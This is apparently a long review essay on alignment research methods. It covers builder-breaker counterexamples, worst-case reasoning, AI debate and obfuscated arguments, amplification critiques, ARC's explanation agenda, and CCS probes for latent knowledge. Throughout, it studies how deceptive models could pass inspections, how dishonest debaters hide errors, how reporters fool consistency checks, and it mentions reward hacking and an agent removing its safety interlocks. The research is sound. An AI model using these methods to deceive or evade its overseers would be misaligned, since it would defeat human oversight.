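Many readers object that real networks don't learn to simulate atoms or to reason from a short list of axioms. Christiano replies that a method that fails on simple thinking will probably fail on complicated thinking too, because he has seen no proposal that needs complexity to work. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as neurons that people can understand, but less likely to have it in every part. This is a problem for the inspection plan, whose researchers have to rule out dishonesty everywhere in the model.

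Christiano lets the builder reject a failure story that contradicts a clear assumption about the world. One such assumption is strategy-stealing, which says roughly that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy a misaligned AI might use to gain influence. Researchers must write down an assumption before using it to discard stories. If every algorithm still looks doomed, they try to combine the failure stories into an argument that alignment is impossible. Christiano would count that as a kind of success, because it could show which facts about the world any working method must rely on.

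A commenter asked how this compared with other standards and proposed a scale of five:

| Standard | When a reviewer accepts the proposal |
|---|---|
| Naive | Somebody can tell a story in which it works |
| Typical case | After a serious search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a serious search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | Nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
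| Security mindset | There is also a full argument from concrete, highly probable premises to the conclusion that the proposal won't fail |

Christiano accepted the label "worst-case" but saw no firm line between a worst-case standard and ordinary paranoia. He expected the remaining failure stories to become less plausible as research progressed. He thought a full argument would come later, when people who had long failed to find a counterexample began to ask why. He also expected experiments to replace much of the theory by then.

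The inspection plan clearly meets the naive standard, because a lie might well leave a trace that inspectors can find. Hubinger and Soares would probably disagree about whether it works in the typical case. The plan fails the worst-case standard because a quantity labelled as the truth might instead track what humans believe. To meet the strictest standard, its proposers would have to state as an assumption that inspectors can tell the truth from what humans believe, and show that this is very probably true.

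Even a full argument can overlook a possible failure. Wei Dai, a commenter with an interest in cryptography, asked why the history of security proofs didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that such proofs rule out only the attacks they model, and that theorists can usually describe others easily. In his experience, practical systems failed in ways well within what a properly paranoid theorist would have considered. He said concrete cases of subtle and surprising errors might change his mind.

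Rohin Shah liked the general method but asked when a failure story is compelling enough to stop work on an algorithm. Critics had raised a basic difficulty with amplification years before Christiano turned to something else, and Shah wanted to know what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves otherwise. He also said that amplification had probably never been free of failure stories, and that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. By his account, then, his decision to move on depended on his judgment of what sort of repair a solution would need, as well as on a plausible counterexample.

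Shah described a minimal story that might count as plausible. Developers train a model and overlook some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation they considered but fails in the one they overlooked, which then occurs. Because no developer can consider every circumstance, this story seems to be a counterexample to every proposal. Christiano wanted to know what the rule of thumb is and why following it in that circumstance would lead the model to kill people. But he couldn't demand every detail, because a complete story would specify billions of parameters. He asks for more detail a limited number of times, then accepts that the story is plausible enough. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's sense of when to stop.

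The standard has a serious weakness as a review practice, because two reviewers could agree on the rule and still reject different proposals. Shah, an experienced researcher who approved of the method, doubted that he could apply it himself. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* similarly complains that Christiano's accounts of his method describe the overall loop but give little detail about the steps.

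Another commenter offered a story that would defeat any competitive plan that relies on AI assistants. In the story, no model is both capable enough to help make other models safe and weak enough for people to be sure that it is safe itself. Developers eventually train a dangerous assistant with nothing trustworthy to check it. The commenter compared this with evolution, which may have produced no creature between the first mammal and humans that met both conditions. The story gives few details, and the comparison is weak evidence about machines that people design. But the inspection plan uses AI assistants, and its description never mentions that they have to be both useful and trustworthy.

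*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) uses a different stopping rule, in which the breaker's turn ends once they have become much more pessimistic about the exact proposal. It also reminds participants of Schneier's law, that anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves. The same worry applies to Christiano's rule, since whether "nobody can think of a plausible failure" depends on who has tried. In the exercise's example, a lab builds an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The breaker points out that a rival could still cause a catastrophe six months later by building an AI that acts on its own. A breaker who looks only for exotic models could easily miss this ordinary problem.

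### Possible failures and probable ones

People can easily mistake a breaker's story for a prediction. Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are confident this will happen. Demski thinks the point is only that reward signals alone can't rule it out. If a builder instead proposed a plan that needed the AI to wirehead, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't. Demski considers both plans about equally doomed. TurnTrout asked whether the two failures were really equally probable.

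The same disagreement underlies TurnTrout's complaint that repeated breaking leads to contorted designs. TurnTrout agreed that a team that had to choose a scheme tomorrow should add up the probabilities of failure as they stand. But a team still deciding what to study can reduce its uncertainty. It could take an agent trained by imitation, use interpretability to find the concepts behind its decisions, then train it with rewards and see which concepts the rewards strengthen. A breaker who has already ruled out reward training would not run this experiment.

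Demski replied that he thinks of the game as a search through a tree of proposals. A counterexample makes one branch look worse, but researchers can return to it if the alternatives look even worse. He suspects that people treat counterexamples as final and forget to return to the proposals. He still wants very rigorous arguments in the end, since humanity may get only one attempt.

Demski's reply is reasonable, but it works only if someone remembers why the team abandoned each branch. A strange story can lead a reviewer to write "this plan assumes that the AI won't model its own reward process" without rejecting the plan. If an experiment later supports the assumption, the team has a reason to reopen the branch. Separating the decision to record an assumption from the decision to reject a plan answers much of TurnTrout's objection and lets the breaker be as imaginative as before.

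Demski also describes a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder claims only that a plan will probably work. If the builder uses an assumption to rule out an unlikely counterexample, that assumption has to be probable enough for the stakes. Suppose a plan works if at least one coin comes up heads. With ten coins, the chance that they all come up tails is 1 in 1,024, which could be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with billions of coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

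The breaker may also argue that one unlikely case suggests many others. If a plan can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The builder would therefore be wrong to dismiss them all just because each is improbable.

A commenter on Christiano's post had wanted to make this sort of assumption about an AI agent they had designed with safety interlocks to make it easier to oversee. The agent might remove the interlocks if its predictive model wrongly forecast that doing so would leave its hardware untouched. The commenter proposed to assume that this error was very unlikely, and to support the assumption with simulations and physical experiments. The probabilistic game clearly allows this, but it is less clear whether Christiano's rule does, because the failure remains possible.

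### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse these reasons. A breaker's reason for assuming the worst determines how they should answer the objection that a counterexample is far-fetched.

| Why assume the worst | How to answer "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
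| An adversary is choosing what happens | The action is strange, but the adversary is looking for actions like it |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so the argument should be about how common bad outcomes are |
| A solution to the hardest case also covers easier ones | The case may be unlikely, but it is worth trying to solve until someone shows that it is impossible |
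| Extra work does most good in worlds that are worse than expected | The case is unlikely, but it is where the work matters most |
| Many unlikely things could each ruin the plan | This one probably won't happen, but somebody should still try to prevent it |

Shlegeris had recently caught himself confusing the threat from a misaligned AI with the risk that training produces one. A misaligned AI will look for gaps in its developers' defences, so ten clever people checking its proposed actions will probably miss something. Blocking some of its strategies achieves very little if others remain. Gradient descent, however, isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model. If half of the models it might find are aligned, the developers have a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. A counterexample in which training finds a particular kind of model therefore needs an estimate of how common such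 models are. That estimate may be unnecessary for a counterexample about what a misaligned model will do once it exists.

This matters for the inspection plan because its developers retrain until a model passes. Suppose that 10 percent of training runs produce an honest model, 85 percent produce a dishonest model that the inspectors catch, and 5 percent produce a dishonest model that passes. A third of the models that pass are then dishonest, even though only one run in twenty produces such a model. These percentages may be far too optimistic if a model knows how the inspectors work and is trying to fool them.

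Christiano's approach mostly belongs in the third row of the table. Shlegeris compares the reason in that row to cryptographers' assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under the assumption also works when nobody is listening. Mary Phuong suggested to him that people should separate the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do.

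Commenters on Shlegeris's post discussed whether the hardest case is solvable at all. One said that worst-case assumptions are often much easier to reason about than realistic ones. Another replied that in machine learning they usually make a problem impossible, and cited the no free lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats any other across all possible problems. A commenter responded that this depends on the goal. No method can predict accurately in the worst case, but asking for one that does nearly as well as the best of some set of alternatives is still sensible. This commenter hoped that stopping a robot from deliberately murdering people was a similarly sensible goal, but didn't know whether it was feasible.

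Part of this dispute disappears when people distinguish finding the best plan from finding an acceptable one. If *f*(*θ*, *x*) measures how well plan *θ* does in world *x*, then

min over *x* of *f*(*θ*, *x*) ≤ average over *x* of *f*(*θ*, *x*).

A plan that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average, but a plan that is good enough on average may not be good enough in the worst case. The plan with the best worst case may be mathematically easier to find, but it may still be unacceptable.

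One participant expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible, and was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would carry over to much more capable systems. They had once tried a competition to build a model that no adversary could fool, and failed completely, but still thought the time was well spent. People may still learn something from trying to meet a standard that nobody can meet, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to reject a proposal.

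### The standard in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still recommend a lot of breaking. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), tsvibt advises newcomers to play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. The post also advises starting with complete proposals, because people who work only on components won't learn about "shell games", where a proposal's difficulty keeps moving to a part that nobody is examining. After a proposal fails, tsvibt suggests stating a broad rule, such as that no proposal can work unless it has a certain feature, and then looking for counterexamples to the rule. This can help a breaker avoid generalising too far. The advice comes without supporting evidence, as tsvibt acknowledges.

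ARC's later work provides an example of a dispute over which counterexamples are too far-fetched. ARC hopes to detect deception by explaining why a model behaves as it does. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a theorist who had left ARC that January pointed out that some facts have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. An algorithm that looks for explanations has to accept such facts as given. But it might then also accept as given that a model always behaves well when people ask it to, and a deceptive model could go undetected.

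An ARC researcher answered in 2026 that the algorithm should prefer the simplest facts it can find. A tiny set of parameters can represent the link between "Barack" and "Obama", but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher admitted that the process that produces the data could discard every sample on which the model misbehaves, as in the breaker's case, but argued that no learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. This is still a judgment about plausibility, but it is easier to dispute than a sense that the story sounds odd, because a critic can try to construct a simple hypothesis that hides deception equally well.

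The reply also changed what ARC was promising. When the critique appeared, ARC had imagined treating some facts about a computation as given, including that a queen is worth nine pawns. By 2026 it aimed to explain everything about a purely computational system and to treat facts as given only when they came from outside data. For instance, ARC's methods should be able to predict how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out many games would. The researcher said that these changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and shifted its difficulty to the earlier steps, but denied that this was a way of avoiding the difficulty. The denial seems fair as long as ARC tests those steps, since a failed prediction about chess would be hard to explain away. The former ARC theorist no longer followed the work closely enough to judge the reply.

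## How was the hidden assumption in debate found?

Debate has an unusually full public record for an alignment proposal, because some of its proposers later tested it and published a failure they couldn't fix. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and that a human judge pick the system that gave the most true and useful information.

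In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of destinations, and the hope is that two strong opponents will choose the line on which the answer depends. The proposal therefore relies on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

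### The argument from complexity theory

To show how far a weak judge might get, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question *q*. If one AI supplies evidence *x* and *H* checks it, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once somebody has found it. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, Alice wins when

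there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that with enough moves and perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers five up to 10 and four above. Bob knows that there are only four up to 10, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a few additions and test whether that number is prime.

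Bob can play this way because he can count the primes in either half himself. If the range runs up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes only about 200 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) steps. Bob may then have good evidence that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to challenge.

The theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues stated this condition and warned that their complexity results were only analogies, but they did not say what a dishonest debater could do if the condition failed. Debate depended on the assumption that an honest debater who knows a conclusion is false can also find the false step with the computing power it has.

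"AI safety via debate" came close to identifying the hidden assumption several times. One of the ten worries it lists is that winning a debate may take more capacity than knowing the answer. But it treats this as a reason debate might produce weaker AI systems, not as a way for a dishonest debater to win. Elsewhere it suggests letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which it says would make intentional lies trivial to discover "if not to refute".

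The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" could not have exposed the problem. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing pixels, one at a time, to a judge that saw nothing else. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The programs chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of a game that lasted at most six moves, so the honest side could search thoroughly for a refutation. The result is decent evidence that honesty can have an advantage, but only where the debaters can explore most of the argument.

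### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

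The team ran debates in a loop. If the honest debater kept winning, they planned to attack the rules harder, with more difficult questions or a bounty for breaking them. If the honest debater lost, they tried to state the problem precisely and changed the rules. This is a builder-breaker game with the useful addition that the breaker had to beat a live opponent in front of a judge, instead of describing how someone might.

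Free-form debates failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. In response, the team had debaters split their arguments into separate claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim at a time.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, or only the ice, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument came under attack. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later, so it can't tailor its answer. In human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy. In theory, cross-examination extended debate to an even larger class of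 problems than PSPACE, but again only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

The next problem was arguments too large for either debater to understand. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could make up a very large, slightly flawed argument, and an honest opponent who knew it contained a flaw but couldn't find it would lose.

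### An error that neither side can locate

By the end of 2020 the team had named this problem but had not solved it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

A small number shows how this can happen. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove that 8,633 is prime. Both sides know that it isn't, because if it were, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, and it doesn't. But this quick test doesn't reveal a factor. If 8,633 isn't prime it must have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 92.9, so the dishonest debater makes two claims:

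- 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 46.
- 8,633 has no factor between 47 and 92.

At least one of these must be false, but an honest debater who has run only the quick test can't say which. With a number this small, a little division is enough to find the factor 89. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048 for their version, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. They doubted that this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that failing to find a factor of a huge number is weak evidence that none exists. They worried more about obfuscated arguments that look like ordinary ones.

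Their logical example shows how well a debater can hide an error. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater chooses an unrelated claim *A* that seems about 50 percent likely, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the "if" statement is false, and otherwise *A* is false. The debater can split each assertion again with a new claim of the same kind. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assertions, and still exactly one is false.

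A judge who compares this argument with a sound one of the same length has very little to go on:

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| False steps | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that 50 random checks find an error | 0 | About 5% |
| Opponent's reply | "Some step is wrong, but I can't say which" | The same |

Checking all 1,024 steps would settle the matter, but it would also make the debate unnecessary, because each side could write out its whole argument and have a checker read it.

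The physics debaters used a looser version of the trick. They chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and then argued for it. After repeating this enough times, a debater was either defending something true or had collected so many false assumptions that a false answer was easy to support. Honest arguments were also messy. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim for the honest side to win.

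Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published a few examples but no success rate. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that clever people can construct such arguments and that their colleagues could not easily refute them. They do not show how often a trained AI would construct them, or how often a better physicist would find the flaws.

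The commenter also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and "this approach feels messy" is hard to defend to somebody who hasn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can basically trust only conclusions that the debaters could have written out and checked in full, which is far less than the 2018 theorem had seemed to justify.

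The researchers didn't claim to have discovered the general problem. Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier, on theoretical grounds, that the best play in a debate can take too much computation to find, but the document linked as evidence of this appears to be private. The experiments, in which people were trying to win, showed that the problem mattered because a dishonest debater can often create it on purpose in ordinary language.

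### Two repairs and their assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) built a limit on computing time into its theorem. In its games, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its strategies must run within a fixed time. Roughly, one side writes out the reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks that step. If a step is wrong, an honest opponent can find it by going through the reasoning.

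This works only if an honest debater can feasibly produce the reasoning in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) objects that this human version may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. A polynomial-time limit doesn't rule this out, because it would allow the human version to be as long as the cube of the AI's version, which would turn 1,000 steps into a billion. Debaters could use the short version as a guide and explore only part of the long one, but then they would run into obfuscated arguments again.

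In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers changed what the opponent has to do. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the procedure like this:

1. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

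The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the 1,024-step argument, it can give every step a 1,023 in 1,024 probability of being true. A prover who doesn't know which step is false can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong.

But a dishonest estimator could give the same numbers for a sound argument. If an argument needs all of its 1,024 independent steps to hold, lowering each step's probability from 100 percent to about 99.9 percent (1,023/1,024) lowers the conclusion's probability from 100 percent to about 37 percent. So the theorem requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change that of the main claim. For example, a conclusion that needs only 600 of 1,000 independent observations to be correct would be very stable.

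The guarantee also assumes that the prover can break a claim into checkable pieces in a reasonable number of rounds, and that the estimator plays the best available strategy against the prover.

The new rules are an improvement. In the 2019 debates, a liar could win with an obfuscated argument, but now a prover who defends a false claim should expect to lose to a well-calibrated estimator. The rules mainly disadvantage honest provers whose only arguments are fragile, so some true claims will go unproved. Irving and colleagues had already judged in 2018 that honest ignorance would be fine, while successful lies could be disastrous.

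The assumptions themselves are more familiar. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that debate could be trusted when an argument was small enough for somebody to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it had many flaws. The 2023 protocol needs something like the small kind, and the 2025 protocol needs something like the robust kind. But Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. The protocols therefore reduce the difficulty only for questions with suitable arguments, and nobody has measured how much of a capable model's knowledge such arguments can support. But the proposers now state the condition openly, so other researchers can look for important facts that violate it.

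### Tests in 2026

Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters played both roles, and larger commercial models acted as the final checker. Training barely worked. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. In one sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level even though it had access to the passage.

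Guan and Hou say that this failure doesn't refute the protocol. They kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so we can learn little from the failure about whether the stability assumption holds. They describe the failure as structural, but their list of limitations includes model size and available computing power, so a larger experiment might go differently. They did find another premise, that ordinary training can reach the strategies for which the theorem holds. Irving and colleagues had questioned a version of this premise in 2018, when they asked whether debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies, and then start lying again.

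Guan and Hou also describe the 2018 theorem as a result about debaters that run in polynomial time, but only the judge had that limit. Eight years later, people working on the repair could still leave out the condition that caused the problem when summarizing the theorem.

Other recent experiments are more encouraging, although they test different premises. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge without an opponent. Debate did better on code, logic and maths, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on maths problems using rewards from an AI judge. When a model was trained alone, its rewards kept rising even after its true accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Training by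 debate reduced this problem. These results are good reasons to keep studying debate. But an opponent's criticism can help a judge on such tasks when nobody has constructed a long argument with an error the opponent can't find.

### The parallel case of amplification

Irving and colleagues had noticed that debate and amplification make similar assumptions about people. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the model can't answer. As one reply to *Debate update* explained, nobody can always tell such a breakdown from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of questions.

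Critics found a second problem with amplification much earlier. Suppose a model has learned to translate by reading huge amounts of text in two languages. People who know only one of the languages can't reproduce this skill by dividing the task among themselves, because none of them has the missing knowledge. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah recalled seeing this objection around 2016 and asked what had changed that made Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

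Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop that he thought was in 2016. At the time he believed the learning itself might happen inside the tree of questions, so the main challenge was to keep that process aligned. Around the same time he started to think amplification would at best supply an "enlightened prior", a well-considered starting point that would then handle updating on evidence. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification could plausibly work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions, and he was discussing them with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving.

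Christiano's public writing lagged behind his thinking, and he said that his later write-ups were largely an attempt to catch up. When Wei Dai asked about an apparent change of mind around *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Christiano replied that it dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as a post from a year and a half earlier. Shah thought the essay mostly stated the old translation objection more clearly and generally. Christiano's clearest essay on his doubts therefore appeared about two years after he first had them.

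In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked a different premise. Amplification builds each AI with the help of the one before, so the first must be good enough to start the process. Yudkowsky argued that a person of average intelligence couldn't build a much smarter person with the right values even in a thousand years. By analogy, the first AI would already have to be very capable, and so dangerous. He expected gradient descent on human-labelled examples to produce a system that mostly did what the labels implied but behaved strangely in unfamiliar cases, making it a poor foundation for later AIs. He also argued that anyone who could check individual steps of thought for properties that add up to safe intelligence would already know enough to build a safe AI directly. While the proposal was still under active development, then,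 Yudkowsky was plainly charging that it relocated the problem.

Christiano answered that the method didn't have to work on the first attempt, because developers could experiment on weaker systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. He compared it to a cryptography library, which takes effort to get right but can then run with larger security settings as computers get faster. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is like this, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90 percent confident that it isn't. That disagreement is unresolved, so Yudkowsky's objection can't yet count as having found a hidden assumption.

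### Why it took so long

In the same reply to Shah, Christiano wrote that the trouble with very large arguments "should have been obvious in advance", but that there had been too many possibly broken things to give each the attention it deserved. He also said that his views stopped changing so quickly in large part because he moved to more applied work in 2016. If he is right, the reviewers thought of enough possible problems but lacked a good way to choose which ones to examine. The condition that failed was stated in the theorem, so someone could have gone through the theorem's conditions one by one and asked which of them real AI systems would violate. This is easier to see in hindsight, because debate's proposers had ten other worries at the time, some of them also serious.

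| | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| When the proposal appeared | May 2018 | Blog posts by about 2016, then a paper in 2018 |
| When somebody named the assumption | In private, several years before the end of 2020; in public, in 2020 | Translation example around 2016; first training step in 2018; fuller public accounts from about 2019 |
| What led them to it | Complexity theory, then human debates in which one side tried to win dishonestly | Discussion of hard cases, and outside criticism |
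| What changed | Barnes and Christiano looked for ways to trust what models learn from data; others designed new debate protocols | Christiano developed imitative generalisation |

For debate, about two years passed between the paper and the first public statement of the problem. For amplification, the delay could be almost nothing or around three years, depending on whether a remembered comment about translation, which Shah could no longer find, counts as a clear written statement. Neither case is strictly a catch, because OpenAI had committed researchers to both ideas before anybody published a full account of the problem. But the warnings came before any developer is known to have relied on either method to certify a system that people couldn't otherwise check.

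## Did counterexamples on paper predict what experiments found?

In OpenAI's debate experiments, people played the parts of the AI systems. Researchers have since tested the premises of two other proposals on trained models, so we can compare the results with earlier criticism. One proposal is to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity, and the other is to make a filter reliable by searching for its failures.

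### A search for knowledge without labels

People can't label the right answers to questions that are beyond them, so a method that needs no labels might keep working after human judgment has stopped being useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method of this kind called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They knew the ELK report and described its problem as a worst-case theoretical one, whereas they wanted to make progress on existing models. CCS works like this:

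1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations, the numbers inside the network at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
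4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each text a probability of being true.

The probe looks along a single direction in the space of activations. If *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two texts, training minimises the average over all questions of

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Some example values show why CCS needs both:

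| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained probe sorts questions into two groups, but nothing in the loss determines which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. This gave CCS a small advantage, because its score on a test set could never fall below 50 percent.

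CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction for any general bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the probe.

A second result seemed more relevant to honesty. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But they noted that a prefix of correct answers affected models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model copying the mistakes. They also said they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable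 test.

Burns and colleagues' argument for CCS depended on the explicit premise that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

### What people had written beforehand

A year earlier, Christiano and colleagues had considered a more demanding consistency check for ELK, which compares a reporter's answers across many situations rather than comparing a statement with its negation. In their example, the diamond in the vault looks safe if the AI either stops the robber or tampers with the camera. Among plans with some innocent-looking property *X*, the predictor predicts tampering 49 percent of the time and a successful defence 1 percent of the time. Humans don't know that *X* is related to tampering, and before seeing the footage they would give each possibility 1 percent.

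The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these cases. An honest reporter attributes nearly all of them to tampering. The footage doesn't favour either explanation, so a human simulator reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a successful defence in about 25 percent. It reports both in only 0.5 percent, because one explanation is enough to account for the footage. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. A developer could penalise this unusually low overlap.

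The breaker responded with a reporter that looks for such patterns in its own answers and adjusts the answers until they pass. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They called this argument far from watertight, and were less sure that cheating would be easy enough for training to favor it.

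Some entrants in ARC's 2022 contest suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's state varies. After the contest, ARC described a counterexample, which was another consistent but dishonest reporter. It uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the footage, then answers questions as if that world were the real one.

Burns discussed a similar danger when the CCS paper came out. He guessed that the language models of the time represented something like what a human would say is true, and that a superhuman model might represent this alongside its own beliefs. CCS could then find the human version instead. But he expected a model to have only a few such truth-like features, because tracking whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with every sentence it reads is of little use. Researchers could then list the candidates and use a little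 extra information to choose the right one.

At least one commenter who knew the ELK counterexamples was also fairly optimistic about CCS. If a model represents truth as a single direction, a probe for it is much simpler than a procedure for working out which answers will look true. The commenter thought this would more likely than not hold for some time past human level.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

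*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) began with a proof that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss without tracking whether an answer is correct. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h* has zero loss because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero.

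A second theorem shows that any probe, including a good one, can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any other way and has the same total loss. Wherever the original probe and the new sorting disagree, the proof replaces both of the probe's probabilities *p* with 1 − *p*. This doesn't change the consistency loss. It doesn't change the confidence loss either, once that loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike, which the original version didn't.

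These theorems prove that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or even that a probe limited to a single direction can represent them. A language model probably has no prominent direction for an even number of letters, for example. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, therefore ran experiments to see which features CCS picks up in practice.

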